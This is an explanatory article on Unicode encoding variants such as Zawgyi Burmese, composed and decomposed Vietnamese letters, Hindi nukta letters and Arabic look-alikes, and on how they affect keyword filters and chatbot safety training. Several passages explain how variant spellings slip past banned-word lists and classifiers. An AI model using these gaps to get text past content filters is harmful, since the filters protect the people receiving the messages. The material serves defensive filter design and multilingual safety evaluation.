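# Same text, different code points: Zawgyi, Unicode normalization and the safety of language models

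## How one text can be stored in several ways

Computers store writing as numbers, and in some languages the same text can be stored as more than one sequence of numbers. The clearest example is Burmese, because for years most phones in Myanmar used an unofficial encoding called Zawgyi, whose numbers conflict with those of Unicode, the international standard for text. Vietnamese, Hindi and several other Asian languages have a milder version of this problem, because a letter with an accent or a dot may be stored as one number or several. People usually can't see the difference on a screen, but software processes the numbers, so the difference may affect which threats a program finds when it searches posts, or how the language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT answers.

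### Code points, bytes and shapes

Unicode assigns every character a number, called its code point. The usual notation is "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits (base 16, with A to F standing for ten to fifteen), so a small Latin a is U+0061. There are 1,114,112 code points, according to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that explains its design. Most are still unassigned. Version 18.0, which the Consortium announced in September 2026, brought the total number of encoded characters to 172,808.

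A character in this sense is often smaller than what a reader would call a letter. Many accents, dots and vowel signs have their own code points. These are called combining marks, and each attaches to the letter before it, so U+0061 (a) followed by U+0308 (two dots) gives ä. Unicode also has a single code point for ä, U+00E4, for compatibility with older character sets. This is the composed form of the letter, and the base letter followed by its marks is the decomposed form.

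Files and networks carry bytes, so software has to convert each code point into bytes. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one to four bytes per code point. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, while a letter in Burmese or in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three.

None of these numbers contains a shape. The shapes come from a font, and rendering software picks among them and positions the accents just before the text appears. Two different sequences can therefore end in the same picture. Kaplan (2012), in *What's the difference between Tiếng Việt, Tiếng Việt, and Tiếng Việt?*, a post on a Microsoft blog, listed three ways of storing the third letter of the Vietnamese name for the Vietnamese language:

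| Form of ế | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| one finished letter | U+1EBF | 3 |
| ê, then an acute accent | U+00EA U+0301 | 4 |
| e, then a circumflex, then an acute accent | U+0065 U+0302 U+0301 | 5 |

Kaplan wrote the post because a colleague had asked why that letter looked wrong on her phone when the other accented letter looked fine. The pictures are not always identical in practice, because a font may place a separate accent badly. She could still easily tell which word it was.

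A program compares two texts by their numbers, not their appearance, so 1EBF does not match 0065 0302 0301. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs*, point out that the ordinary equality test in the programming language Python and its counterpart in C treat a composed é and a decomposed é as unequal. *Normalization in HTML and CSS*, guidance from the web standards organisation W3C, gives an example. If an author writes the Hungarian word *világ* composed in a web page and decomposed in its style sheet, the style fails to apply, and nobody can see why by looking at the source text. A list of banned words can fail for the same reason.

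### Three kinds of variant

A variant is one of several code point sequences that people read as the same text. How hard it is to reconcile variants depends mostly on whether the Unicode standard defines them as equivalent.

The three forms of the Vietnamese ế in the table are canonically equivalent, which is Unicode's formal way of saying that different code point sequences are the same text. Whistler (2025), in *Unicode Normalization Forms*, defines such sequences as representing the same abstract character and adds that, correctly displayed, they "should always have the same visual appearance and behavior". Normalization rewrites all canonically equivalent sequences as one sequence, so that a plain comparison of numbers gives the right answer. NFC composes letters where the standard allows it, and would turn every row of the table into U+1EBF. NFD decomposes them, and would turn every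 row into the three-part sequence. (A more aggressive form, NFKC, also merges characters that differ in style or format, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary one.) For matching, the choice between NFC and NFD matters less than applying the same one to both texts. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* says that programs should always treat canonically equivalent strings as equal, but programmers can easily forget to do this, as the Python and C comparisons show.

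Other sequences look alike but have no such formal link. The Hindi letter आ, a long *a* at the start of a syllable, has the code point U+0906. A typist can produce the same shape by entering अ, the short *a* (U+0905), and then a vowel sign that adds a vertical stroke (U+093E). The Unicode Consortium's chapter on South Asian scripts lists this two-part sequence under the heading "Do Not Use". That advice is for people and keyboards, and normalization does not enforce it, so NFC leaves both sequences unchanged and they remain unequal. Johny (2023), in *Beyond NFC with Nisaba library*, describes many such strings in the Brahmic scripts, the family that includes Devanagari, Tamil and Burmese writing. Reconciling them takes extra rules for each script.

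Competing encodings are worse, because the same code points stand for different letters. Zawgyi is a font encoding, an unofficial encoding whose text reads correctly only in the font made for it. It reuses the code points that Unicode had set aside for the scripts of Myanmar. *Fixing Burmese* (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018), a set of slides from a Google team, gives the country's name in both encodings. The first syllable, မြန်, is U+1019 U+103C U+1014 U+103A in standard Unicode and U+103B U+1019 U+1014 U+1039 in Zawgyi. The last code point in the Zawgyi version, U+1039, marks the end of the syllable, but in standard Unicode it puts the next consonant underneath. Software that reads Zawgyi text as standard Unicode therefore gets wrong letters or illegible text. The slides also show the effect on search. In mid-2017, Google found about 3 million results for the name typed in standard Unicode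 and about 100,000 for the name in Zawgyi.

Normalization cannot help with Zawgyi, because the two versions of the syllable are different texts under Unicode's rules. Someone has to work out which encoding a message uses and then convert it. The Unicode Consortium's *Myanmar* explains that no single font can show both encodings correctly, because a font cannot determine which letter a given number is meant to represent.

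Lookalike letters from another script, such as a Cyrillic о in an English word, are a different problem, because the writer has replaced one letter with another.

### Where the variants come from

Most variants come from keyboards, phones and old software, and the people typing don't know they are producing them. Some people may use unusual code points to get past filters, and anyone who finds a variant that a filter misses can use it on purpose.

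Vietnamese on Windows shows how this happens. An earlier post on the same blog, *What to do with the Vietnamese keyboard on Windows?* (2005), says Microsoft's own keyboard makes extensive use of intermediate forms that are neither NFC nor NFD, like the middle row of the table. Kaplan attributed this to an older Microsoft character set for Vietnamese, on which the company had based the keyboard. Apple's Vietnamese keyboard produces composed letters, as Kew (2009) noted on a W3C mailing list. Two people can therefore type the same sentence on two computers and produce different code points. It is harder to say how often this happens. A commenter on Kaplan's post said that most Vietnamese use separate typing software such as UniKey, so the number of Windows computers in Vietnam is a poor guide to the amount of half-composed text.

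The W3C says that most keyboards for European languages output NFC, but that keyboards for many other languages are less likely to. Much of the text on the web is also in NFC, according to the Unicode Consortium, though the file manager on Apple's computers still decomposes file names. A filter tested only on French or German could easily run for years without receiving a decomposed letter.

Even careful professional collections contain mixtures. Gorman and Pinter found the Hindi word for "flood" spelled with two different code point sequences in a single treebank, a body of sentences that linguists have annotated for grammar. When they normalized the data and retrained a program that analyses sentence structure, its score rose from 87.09 to 87.38 out of 100. The gain was small, so a few canonically equivalent variants do not necessarily do a system serious harm. But they are less of a problem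 for a grammar program trained on both spellings than for a banned-word list that holds only one, which will miss the other every time.

Zawgyi was the normal way to write Burmese in Myanmar. Some manufacturers installed the Zawgyi font instead of a Unicode one, and users can't change the system fonts on most mobile devices. Carr and colleagues classed 78.7% of the Burmese search queries that Google received in mid 2017 as strongly Zawgyi and 0.9% as strongly Unicode. The rest were uncertain. A safety system that treated Zawgyi as a sign of bad intent would have flagged most people writing Burmese.

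### One message, from keyboard to screen

Suppose a man in Yangon types a Burmese message on a phone that uses Zawgyi. The keyboard determines the message's code points as he types. His screen shows the letters he intended because the phone's font matches its keyboard, so he has no reason to think anything is unusual.

The service then stores the message as bytes. Nothing in the bytes marks them as Zawgyi, since the code points they encode all fall in the range that Unicode reserves for Myanmar's scripts. Some services normalize text when they store it, which merges the different forms of a Vietnamese ế but does not turn Zawgyi into standard Burmese.

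The message may next go through a safety filter, which checks text for harmful content separately from any model that answers. The filter may be a keyword list or a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be, say, hate speech. A keyword list in standard Unicode will generally miss the same words in Zawgyi, and a classifier's accuracy is limited by its training examples. A service can put a converter in front of the filter. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, a 2019 engineering post, reports that the company had begun about a year earlier to convert all content to standard Unicode before running its classifiers.

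If the man is writing to a chatbot, the message also goes to a tokenizer. This program cuts text into tokens, numbered pieces that may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes, and the language model receives only the token numbers. Some tokenizers begin with a normalizer, which applies a normalization form before the text is cut. If neither the normalizer nor an earlier step has merged two variants, they generally become different tokens. Models that work directly on bytes skip the cutting, but the variants' bytes differ too, so Gorman and Pinter warn that such models are not immune.

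How well the model then interprets the text depends largely on how much text of that kind was in its training data. The model has also had safety training, a further stage that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. There may be no separate check at this point, because the same network both interprets the request and declines it. Developers often run a filter over the model's answer too, so both the input and the output may be checked.

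The last stage is the reader's screen. A message written in Zawgyi is readable on a phone that also uses Zawgyi but appears jumbled in a standard Unicode font. Facebook therefore compares the encoding of a post with that of the reader's device and converts the text if they differ. Human moderators also need the text to display correctly, and one of Facebook's stated reasons for favouring Unicode was that they could then judge a post without knowing how its author had encoded it.

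Different programs, sometimes from different companies, often handle these stages, and fixing the text at one stage does not fix it at the others. It can even make filtering less reliable. If a tokenizer normalizes Vietnamese text but the keyword filter before it does not, the filter may miss a keyword that then reaches the model in its normalized form.

### When a variant becomes a safety gap

A safety gap exists if a person or a model can read a variant that the safety measure cannot. Suppose a filter misses a threat written in Zawgyi. This is a safety gap if the recipients have Zawgyi phones, because they can read the threat. If they all have a standard Unicode font and no converter, they see a jumble, and the filter's failure does little harm.

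A chatbot's model may understand some variants of a text better than others. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in Burmese in standard Unicode but only 60 of the same 100 in Zawgyi. The replies to the other 40 Zawgyi requests might be muddled because the model didn't understand them, in which case Zawgyi users are getting bad service but no dangerous help. Or the replies might be competent answers, which would mean that the safety training has failed to carry over to text the model understands well. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so a proper test has to give the model the same requests in each variant and measure both how well it understands them and how often it refuses.

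A gap can also open without any change to the safety measure. A model that cannot read Zawgyi cannot help Burmese speakers who write in it, whether their requests are ordinary or harmful. If a later version learns to read Zawgyi while the filter in front of it still recognises only Burmese in standard Unicode, the model can help with ordinary requests in Zawgyi, but also with harmful ones that the filter was meant to block.

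## Composed, decomposed and look-alike spellings in Vietnamese and Indic scripts

Unicode normalization makes some variants identical and leaves others unchanged. The result depends on data that the Unicode Consortium had largely settled by 2001, and is hard to guess from how a letter looks. Under NFC, a Vietnamese e with two marks becomes one code point, while a Hindi letter with a single dot becomes two. Some Arabic words that look exactly alike stay different under every normalization form.

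### How normalization works

A program that normalizes text first decomposes it, even when the goal is composed text. The Unicode Character Database, the data files that accompany the standard, gives a decomposition for each composed letter. Whistler explains that the program has to apply these decompositions repeatedly, because the result of one may contain a letter that also decomposes. For example, Vietnamese ệ splits into ẹ and a circumflex, and ẹ then splits into e and a dot below.

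The program then sorts the marks on each letter in ascending order of canonical combining class, a number that for Latin accents mostly reflects position. The dot below has class 220 and the circumflex, which sits above the letter, has class 230, so the dot goes before the circumflex whichever the typist entered first. Ordinary letters have class 0, so they never move and no mark moves past them.

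Normalization preserves the order of marks of the same class, because that order affects what the reader sees. An e followed by a circumflex and then an acute accent is the Vietnamese ế. If the acute accent comes first, the result is an é with a circumflex on top, which is not a Vietnamese letter, and normalization keeps the two distinct.

NFD stops at this point. For NFC, the program goes through the text again from the start, looking for a letter and a mark that can be written together as a single code point. It replaces each such pair with that code point until none are left, except where the code point is on an exclusion list.

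The sorting step matters a lot in Arabic, where a letter can carry both a vowel mark and a shadda, the sign for a doubled consonant. Gorman and Pinter found the word for "number" stored with the vowel mark first in one collection of annotated sentences and with the shadda first in a collection of news transcripts. Normalization always puts the vowel mark first. The Unicode Consortium does not guarantee that its order makes linguistic sense in any given script, but it does guarantee that equivalent texts will end up in the same order, which is all a filter needs.

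### Five ways to store ệ

The letter ệ occurs in *Việt*, so anyone who writes the name of the country or the language uses it. It is an e with a circumflex above and a dot below, and there are five ways to store it:

| Form of ệ | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| one finished letter | U+1EC7 | E1 BB 87 |
| ê, then a dot below | U+00EA U+0323 | C3 AA CC A3 |
| ẹ, then a circumflex | U+1EB9 U+0302 | E1 BA B9 CC 82 |
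| e, then a dot below, then a circumflex | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | 65 CC A3 CC 82 |
| e, then a circumflex, then a dot below | U+0065 U+0302 U+0323 | 65 CC 82 CC A3 |

NFC turns every row into U+1EC7, and NFD turns every row into the fourth. NFC has to take letters apart before joining them, as the form with ê and a dot below shows. Unicode defines ệ as ẹ plus a circumflex and has no entry that joins ê to a dot below, so a routine that only looked for ready-made pairs would leave this form unchanged. NFC splits ê into e and a circumflex and moves the dot ahead of the circumflex. It then joins e and the dot into ẹ, and ẹ and the circumflex into ệ.

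If each letter varied independently, a phrase with three such letters would have 125 possible spellings. Real text varies less, because a keyboard usually produces the same form throughout. Even so, calling a normalization function once is better than adding every spelling to a banned-word list.

Vietnamese treats ê as a separate vowel and uses the dot below it to mark the tone. Microsoft's keyboard therefore encodes ệ as ê followed by a separate dot character, while Apple's keyboard encodes it as a single character.

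The fully decomposed form turns up in file names from Apple computers. As the Unicode Consortium explains, the old HFS+ file system stored names in a variant of NFD, and the file manager still decomposes them. A moderation system that checks the names of uploaded files may therefore receive decomposed Vietnamese that nobody typed in that form. The other two forms are probably rarer. Conversion software or someone trying to get past a filter might produce them. NFC handles them just as easily.

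Programmers can still get this wrong when text arrives in pieces. Suppose one piece ends in ê and the next begins with a combining dot below. Each piece is in NFC, but the joined text is not, because NFC requires the single character ệ. Whistler points out that this can happen with all four normalization forms, including NFD, since a mark at the start of the second piece may have to move in front of one at the end of the first. A service that assembles a message from several parts should normalize it after joining them, or at least renormalize the characters around each join. Splitting normalized text is safe because every part remains normalized.

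Normalization usually takes little computation, so speed is a weak reason to skip it. It never changes plain English text, and NFC also leaves unchanged any text that uses only the 256 code points of Latin-1, an older set that covers most western European languages. For other text, the Unicode data files label each code point "yes", "no" or "maybe" to show whether it can occur in a given form. A program can check these labels and the order of the marks, and will usually find that the string needs no changes.

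### Why Hindi ढ़ comes apart

The Hindi letter ढ़ is ढ with a dot underneath, called a nukta, which changes the sound. It is the last letter of बाढ़ ("flood"), which Gorman and Pinter found in two spellings in one Hindi treebank.

| Form of ढ़ | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| one finished letter | U+095D | E0 A5 9D |
| ढ, then a nukta | U+0922 U+093C | E0 A4 A2 E0 A4 BC |

NFC uses a single code point for ệ, but it decomposes eight Devanagari consonants with a nukta, U+0958 to U+095F. The Unicode Consortium's *Devanagari* (2025), the official chart for the script, lists them as composition exclusions, with the note "The NFC form is the same as the decomposed sequence." NFC therefore turns U+095D into U+0922 U+093C, which lengthens it from three bytes to six.

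NFC does compose three other letters with a nukta in the same chart, U+0929, U+0931 and U+0934, which are not among the exclusions. The chart marks all three as letters for transcribing sounds from the Dravidian languages of southern India. A program therefore has to look up each letter, because the nukta alone doesn't determine whether NFC composes it. Calling NFC "the composed form" is convenient but inaccurate for some everyday Hindi letters.

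Gorman and Pinter also make this mistake when they write that NFKC composes the nukta with its letter. NFKC uses the same recomposition step as NFC, with the same exclusions, so it leaves the nukta separate. The mistake does not affect their finding that the parser improved, because the improvement required only that both spellings be converted to the same form.

It could matter more to someone who maintains a filter. Whistler notes that excluded characters cannot occur in text normalized to any of the four forms. If a team converts incoming posts to NFC but leaves its Hindi word list as typed, an entry that contains U+095D can never match anything, although it looks correct to the person who maintains the list. The team has to normalize the list as well as the posts.

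Older encoding practice probably explains the exclusions. The Unicode Consortium says one goal of NFC was to match existing encodings where possible, and some of those stored letters as separate parts. India's earlier national standard, ISCII, was one of them. A mapping table in the source code of the DragonFly BSD operating system pairs each of these Hindi letters with two ISCII bytes, the second of which is always the nukta. NFC therefore keeps Hindi close to ISCII, just as it keeps French close to older European encodings.

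Bengali has the same split. The Unicode Consortium's *Bengali* (2025) lists three consonants with a nukta that NFC leaves decomposed:

| Letter | One code point | Form under NFC |
|---|---|---|
| ড় | U+09DC | U+09A1 U+09BC |
| ঢ় | U+09DD | U+09A2 U+09BC |
| য় | U+09DF | U+09AF U+09BC |

But NFC does compose the Bengali vowel sign ো, which has one part on each side of its consonant. NFC replaces the two parts, U+09C7 and U+09BE, with the single code point U+09CB. Correctly normalized Bengali therefore contains both composed and decomposed letters, sometimes in the same word.

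ICANN (2025), the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, published strict draft rules for Bengali domain names. The rules bar the three single code points because they are not in NFC, and allow the nukta only in the three sequences in the last column of the table. A registry can do this because it is free to reject a name, but a social network has to convert Bengali posts because it can't reasonably reject them all.

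### Why Yorùbá cannot have what Vietnamese has

Yorùbá, a West African language with more than 40 million speakers, often needs a dot below and an accent above on the same letter, as Vietnamese does. The dot distinguishes the vowels ẹ and ọ from e and o, and the accent marks the tone. Unicode has single code points for ẹ and ọ, and for the Vietnamese ệ and ộ, but it has none for ẹ́, ẹ̀, ọ́ and ọ̀ and will not add any under its present rules.

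The obstacle is the Consortium's promise that a string normalized under one version of Unicode will stay normalized under every later version, provided it contains only characters that the earlier version had assigned. If the Consortium added a single code point for ọ́ and let NFC compose it, existing text that stores the letter as ọ plus an accent, which is correct NFC today, would no longer be normalized. Two computers using different versions of the standard could then get different results when checking whether two file names or user names are the same.

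To prevent this, the Consortium fixed the composition rules at version 3.1, in 2001. A new code point for ọ́ would have to go on the exclusion list, and NFC would always decompose it, as it does with ढ़. The Vietnamese letters are exempt only because they were already in Unicode when the rules were fixed.

*Yorùbá in Unicode* (Túbòsún, 2026) describes the practical problems this causes. When a Nigerian newspaper printed one of Túbòsún's articles in 2018, the vowels with tone marks came out as boxes and other unreadable characters. Twitter counted the marks towards its 140-character limit. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, offers the Yorùbá letters as if they were single characters but sends them to the application as sequences of code points. Some people avoid the marks by respelling their names with English letters, such as "Horlarwahley" for Oláwálé, which no normalization form can undo.

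Túbòsún wants the Consortium to encode the four letters after all, and the complaint about fairness is reasonable. Vietnamese has its letters because they were in Unicode early enough, not because it needed them more. But encoding the four letters would do little for search or filters. The paper itself concedes that they "cannot usefully be encoded now", since NFC would decompose them again.

The Consortium could avoid that by giving the new letters no decomposition, but then they would look identical to the existing sequences without being equivalent to them. It did something like this in 2014 with the Arabic letter U+08A1, which looks the same as an older letter followed by a combining mark. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees internet standards, responded in 2015 by advising people to avoid code points that might cause such problems.

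NFC already gives every canonically equivalent spelling of ọ́ a single form, U+1ECD U+0301, so a search engine that normalizes both the query and the text will match them. Túbòsún's clearest examples of failed searches come instead from substitute marks in British Library records. The cataloguers' software had no provision for Yorùbá, so they replaced the dot below with an ogonek (a small hook) in some records and with a cedilla or a short vertical line in others. These marks have different code points, and Unicode does not treat any of them as equivalent to the dot. A reader who types *imọlẹ* with the standard dots will therefore not find a 1901 book with that word in its title. A new code point for ọ́ would not repair that record, but a rule that maps the substitute marks to the dot would.

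### What NFKC merges and what it loses

NFKC differs from NFC only in the first step, when it takes the text apart. In that step, it also replaces characters that Unicode regards as specially styled or formatted versions of other characters. The ligature ﬁ becomes f and i, and the single-character Roman numeral Ⅳ becomes I and V. Full-width Latin letters, which exist to line up with Chinese characters, become ordinary ones. The recomposition step does not restore the replaced characters.

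NFKC closes some easy ways around a keyword list, but it also changes what some texts mean. For example, 2⁵ becomes 25, and certain styled letters that mathematicians use to stand for different things become the same plain letter. The conversion is irreversible and can make text much longer. The Arabic honorific ﷺ expands from one code point to eighteen. Whistler warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text and compares it to changing capitals to lower case, which helps with matching but sometimes destroys information. The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and prefers NFKC for identifiers such as user names, especially where security is a concern. A filter can use NFKC without losing information if it checks a converted copy of a message and leaves the original unchanged.

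Like NFC, NFKC turns all five forms of the Vietnamese letter ệ into U+1EC7 and leaves the Hindi letter ढ़ as two code points. Unicode also contains old code points for the shapes an Arabic letter takes at the beginning, middle and end of a word. NFKC replaces these with the ordinary letter, while NFC does not. Neither NFC nor NFKC merges different letters just because they look the same.

### Look-alikes that no form merges

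Arabic script has some well-documented cases. *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* (Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues, 2022) lists six ways of storing رئيس, the Arabic word for "leader". The word contains the letter yeh, roughly a y, twice, the first time with a small sign called a hamza on top.

| Spelling | Code points | Appearance | Does NFC fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | U+0631 U+0626 U+064A U+0633 | رئيس | already correct |
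| yeh and hamza as separate code points | U+0631 U+064A U+0654 U+064A U+0633 | same | yes |
| alef maksura (a dotless relative of yeh) and hamza | U+0631 U+0649 U+0654 U+064A U+0633 | same | no |
| Persian yeh as the second yeh | U+0631 U+0626 U+06CC U+0633 | same | no |
| Persian yeh and hamza as the first yeh | U+0631 U+06CC U+0654 U+064A U+0633 | extra dots | no |
| Persian yeh in both places | U+0631 U+06CC U+0654 U+06CC U+0633 | extra dots | no |

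NFC repairs one of the five non-standard spellings. Two of the other four look exactly like the standard word, and the last two differ only by small dots that a reader could easily overlook.

Unicode encodes Arabic and Persian yeh separately because they look different at the end of a word, where the Arabic letter keeps the two dots beneath it and the Persian one loses them. In the middle of a word they look the same. Kaf also has two code points, U+0643 for Arabic and U+06A9 for Persian, and their shapes differ at the end of a word but usually not at the beginning. Someone who types the Persian word کتاب ("book") on an Arabic keyboard will therefore produce a word that looks right to Persian readers but does not match a Persian word list.

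Variant spellings also arise when Unicode lacks a letter. Unicode encoded the last letter of the alphabet for Torwali, a language of northern Pakistan, two years after the original proposal. Doctor and colleagues found that keyboards and font converters often substitute a similar letter from another language, then take time to switch to the right code point once it exists.

Indic scripts have other look-alikes besides the two-part spelling of Hindi आ. In Malayalam, the main language of the Indian state of Kerala, certain consonants have a special form, called a chillu letter, when no vowel follows them. Until 2008, Unicode text encoded the chillu ൻ as three code points: the ordinary letter ന (U+0D28), a sign that removes its vowel (U+0D4D) and an invisible zero-width joiner (U+200D). Unicode then gave the letter its own code point, U+0D7B, but did not make it canonically equivalent to the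 old sequence. Malayalam text from before and after the change can therefore look the same but fail to match, even after normalization.

Khmer, the script of Cambodia, writes some consonants in a small form below the previous one. A typist enters this subscript as the sign U+17D2 followed by the consonant. The sequences ក្ដ and ក្ត normally look identical, although the first contains the letter ដ (U+178A) and the second ត (U+178F). The correct letter depends on the word, so a filter would need a dictionary to identify it, or would have to treat the two letters as the same in that position.

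The order of Khmer signs also varies. The standard places a subscript before the vowel sign, but some software displays both orders the same way. The sorting step that fixes *Việt* does not reorder these signs, because Khmer vowel signs have combining class 0.

Unicode normalization can treat similar-looking vowel signs differently in different scripts. The Khmer vowel sign ោ, like the Bengali ো, has one part on each side of its consonant, and a typist can imitate it by entering the two parts separately, as U+17C1 and U+17B6. Unicode defines the two Bengali parts as equivalent to the single sign, so NFC merges them, but it defines no such equivalence for Khmer, so the two Khmer spellings stay different.

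Invisible joiners pose another difficulty because they affect a word's appearance only in some positions. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) and non-joiner (U+200C) control whether neighbouring letters merge into a combined shape. Gorman and Pinter mention that Malayalam and Telugu use the non-joiner, and Marathi and Sinhala the joiner, to prevent unwanted combinations. In other positions, such as between two letters that would never combine, these characters have no visible effect. Neither NFC nor NFKC removes them. A filter could ignore them all when it looks for matches, but deleting them from the text would damage correct spellings in those languages.

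### Rules for one script at a time

The Unicode Consortium (2026) describes a data file, DoNotEmit.txt, that helps with some cases normalization leaves unchanged. It lists characters and sequences that keyboards should not ordinarily produce, with preferred replacements. The list draws on the standard's "Do Not Use" tables, which advise against storing आ in two parts. The file is only informative, so software can ignore it and still conform to Unicode. It has also needed corrections, and recommendations to the Unicode Consortium in 2024 included an item about a wrong replacement for U+0149, an old letter from Afrikaans. A developer could reasonably use the list to prepare text for matching, but probably shouldn't use it to rewrite what users have posted.

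Google's open-source library Nisaba goes further. Doctor and colleagues built its handling of Arabic script in layers. The first is ordinary NFC. Next, what they call visual rules replace a sequence with another that looks identical. A few of these rules apply to every language, but most apply to only one. The Urdu rules, for example, turn an Arabic kaf into the Persian letter except at the end of a word, where the two look different. A final layer of "reading" rules makes visible changes, such as removing the extra dots in the last two spellings of "leader".

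Most of these rules depend on the language. The Arabic letter waw with a small vowel sign above it looks the same as U+06C7, a separate letter in Uyghur and Kazakh. Merging them makes sense in Uyghur, but in Arabic the sign is an optional vowel. Even specialists can be inconsistent about this. Doctor and colleagues first say that the merger should apply only to languages that have the letter, but later give it as an example of a rule for all languages. Filtering short posts is harder because the filter must first infer the language, perhaps from five or six words that mix Urdu with Arabic.

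The extra normalization rules seem worthwhile for language technology. Doctor and colleagues tested them on eight languages, including Urdu, Sindhi, Uyghur and Kurdish, by comparing machine translation and statistical language models with and without them. Performance improved by a statistically significant amount in most conditions. The experiments show that the variants make a language harder to learn from text, but they did not include safety filters or chatbots, so it is still unknown whether the variants let harmful messages through.

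Several other groups have written rules for Indic scripts. *Unicode Normalization and Grapheme Parsing of Indic Languages* (Ansary, Adib and colleagues, 2024) covers the scripts of seven languages. It presents a normalizer that corrects inconsistent sequences and a parser that splits text into graphemes, the units a reader would count as single characters. The Indic NLP Library's normalizer, documented in Kunchukuttan's *Source code for indicnlp.normalize.indic_normalize*, uses one standard form where several exist, deletes some control characters and handles typical mistakes from typing on a Latin keyboard. For Tamil and Sinhala, *grapheme-kit* (2026) applies NFC and then its own corrections for each script. These tools may use different standard forms, so two teams could both normalize carefully and still produce text that doesn't match.

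The Bureau of Indian Standards is trying to prevent variants from being created. Its *AKSHAR* (2025) lists the characters that Hindi uses, gives formal rules for which combinations are valid, and includes a program for testing them. If keyboard makers follow it, new Hindi text should contain fewer variants, but old text will keep the ones it has.

### How common the variants are

There are few measurements of how often these variants occur in ordinary text. The Unicode Consortium calls text outside NFC rare but gives no figure. An average over all text could hide a serious problem in a smaller language, because plain English is automatically in NFC. Hindi is an obvious candidate for such a problem, since the letters ढ़ and ड़ occur in common words such as पढ़ना, "to read", and बड़ा, "big", and any text that stores them as single code points is outside NFC.

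The collections researchers have examined show that variants exist, but not how common they are. The Hindi treebank contained both spellings of "flood" until its maintainers fixed the inconsistency, and the gains Doctor and colleagues measured suggest that look-alikes are common enough in the eight languages to affect training. For Hindi, the rate would be easy to measure. Someone could search a large collection of raw posts, where normalization has not yet replaced the eight code points from U+0958 to U+095F, and compare their total with the number of two-part sequences. Arabic and Persian look-alikes would be harder to count, because an Arabic kaf in a Persian post may be an error or part of an Arabic quotation.

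## How Zawgyi differs from standard Unicode Burmese, and how software tells them apart

Zawgyi reuses Unicode's Myanmar code points, so the same sequence may be valid Burmese in both encodings but spell different syllables. Software therefore has to guess which encoding the writer used, and it may be wrong when the message is short.

### Why Burmese acquired a second encoding

Burmese is hard to display because signs go above, below, to the left of and around a consonant, and many change shape to make room for their neighbours. Early versions of Windows could not position or reshape them this way. According to Hotchkiss's 2016 history, *Battle of the fonts*, Ngwe Tun worked around the problem in his commercial font Myazedi by giving each shape its own code point and leaving the typist to pick the right one.

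Myazedi cost $100 for a user and $1,000 for a developer, which most companies in Myanmar could not afford in 2002. Zawgyi came out in 2006 and was free. According to Hotchkiss, it looked very much like Myazedi, and its first version still contained some of Ngwe Tun's copyright messages. Ngwe Tun threatened to sue, and the modified version of Zawgyi that followed made copying harder to prove and was even further from Unicode.

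A standard alternative existed by then. Windows XP could render Burmese after its second service pack, and a Unicode font called Myanmar1 appeared in 2005, but setting them up took some technical knowledge. Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate from Zawgyi* (2019) also cites international sanctions as a cause. Windows computers in Myanmar had no native support for Burmese, so the easiest fix was to install the free Zawgyi font and keyboard.

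The standard itself was also unfinished. Unicode 4.1 could represent the medial consonants, small signs for y, r, w and h that attach to another consonant, only as sequences of other characters. Ye Myat Thu, a developer of Zawgyi, said in Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode* that Unicode 4.1 could not support them, which slightly overstates the problem. Version 5.1 added separate code points for them in 2008 and doubled the number of Myanmar characters from 78 to 156.

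Zawgyi had spread by 2008. The monk-led protests of 2007 and Cyclone Nargis in 2008 sent people online for news, and a popular news portal, planet.com.mm, used Zawgyi and linked to the font. Hotchkiss also reports that some later releases put Zawgyi into Microsoft's Arial font or installed it as a browser plug-in that users could not remove.

Smartphones then brought Zawgyi to people who had never chosen a font. Android has had a Unicode font for Burmese since version 4.4, but some manufacturers replaced it on phones for South-East Asia, according to *Myanmar: Android Zawgyi and Unicode*, a support page from the software company Dimagi. The page lists a Samsung Galaxy Core Prime, bought in Myanmar with Android 4.4.4, that used Zawgyi. Samsung and Huawei were the country's most popular brands in 2016, and both sold phones with Zawgyi support already installed. If only one manufacturer had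 switched to Unicode, messages from its customers' friends would have looked broken on its phones.

### Shapes instead of letters

Standard Unicode gives each Burmese sign one code point and leaves its shape to the font. Zawgyi gives separate code points to different shapes of the same sign. The medial r, for example, is a line that wraps around its consonant. It is wide for some consonants, narrow for others, and sometimes cut short to leave room for a vowel. Unicode has one code point for it, U+103C, while fonts such as Zawgyi have as many as eight.

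In Zawgyi, typists can pick a slightly wrong shape and still get a word that looks right. Hotchkiss counts six ways to write *myo*, "town", that look correct, and many more that look odd but are legible. Adding one Zawgyi spelling of each banned word to a filter's list is therefore not enough. Standard Unicode comes much closer to one spelling per word, although the Unicode Consortium warns that text can still be malformed if its code points are in the wrong order.

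Zawgyi also stores some signs in the order they appear on the line. The Burmese vowel sign ေ appears to the left of its consonant. Standard Unicode stores it after the consonant, so the syllable ဘော is U+1018 U+1031 U+102C. Zawgyi usually stores the vowel first, giving U+1031 U+1018 U+102C. According to Global Voices, many users found this visual order easier to learn. That is not a good reason to keep the encoding, though, because a keyboard can accept signs in visual order and store them in standard order. MIMU's *Why Stop Zawgyi Use Unicode* (2016), a slide presentation, told Burmese users that they could go on typing as before and the computer would reorder the signs.

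Because these extra shapes need their own code points, Zawgyi uses all 160 in Unicode's basic Myanmar block, while standard Burmese uses about 80, according to Carr and colleagues. The other 80 or so are mostly for minority languages such as Shan, Mon and Karen, so a phone with only the Zawgyi font cannot display those languages properly. Carr and colleagues put Shan speakers at 3.2 million and Karen speakers at 2.6 million, so this is a serious problem even apart from filtering.

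Five very common signs have moved by one place:

| Sign | Standard Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| asat (shows that a consonant has no vowel) | U+103A | U+1039 |
| medial y | U+103B | U+103A |
| medial r | U+103C | U+103B, and other shapes elsewhere |
| medial w | U+103D | U+103C |
| medial h | U+103E | U+103D |

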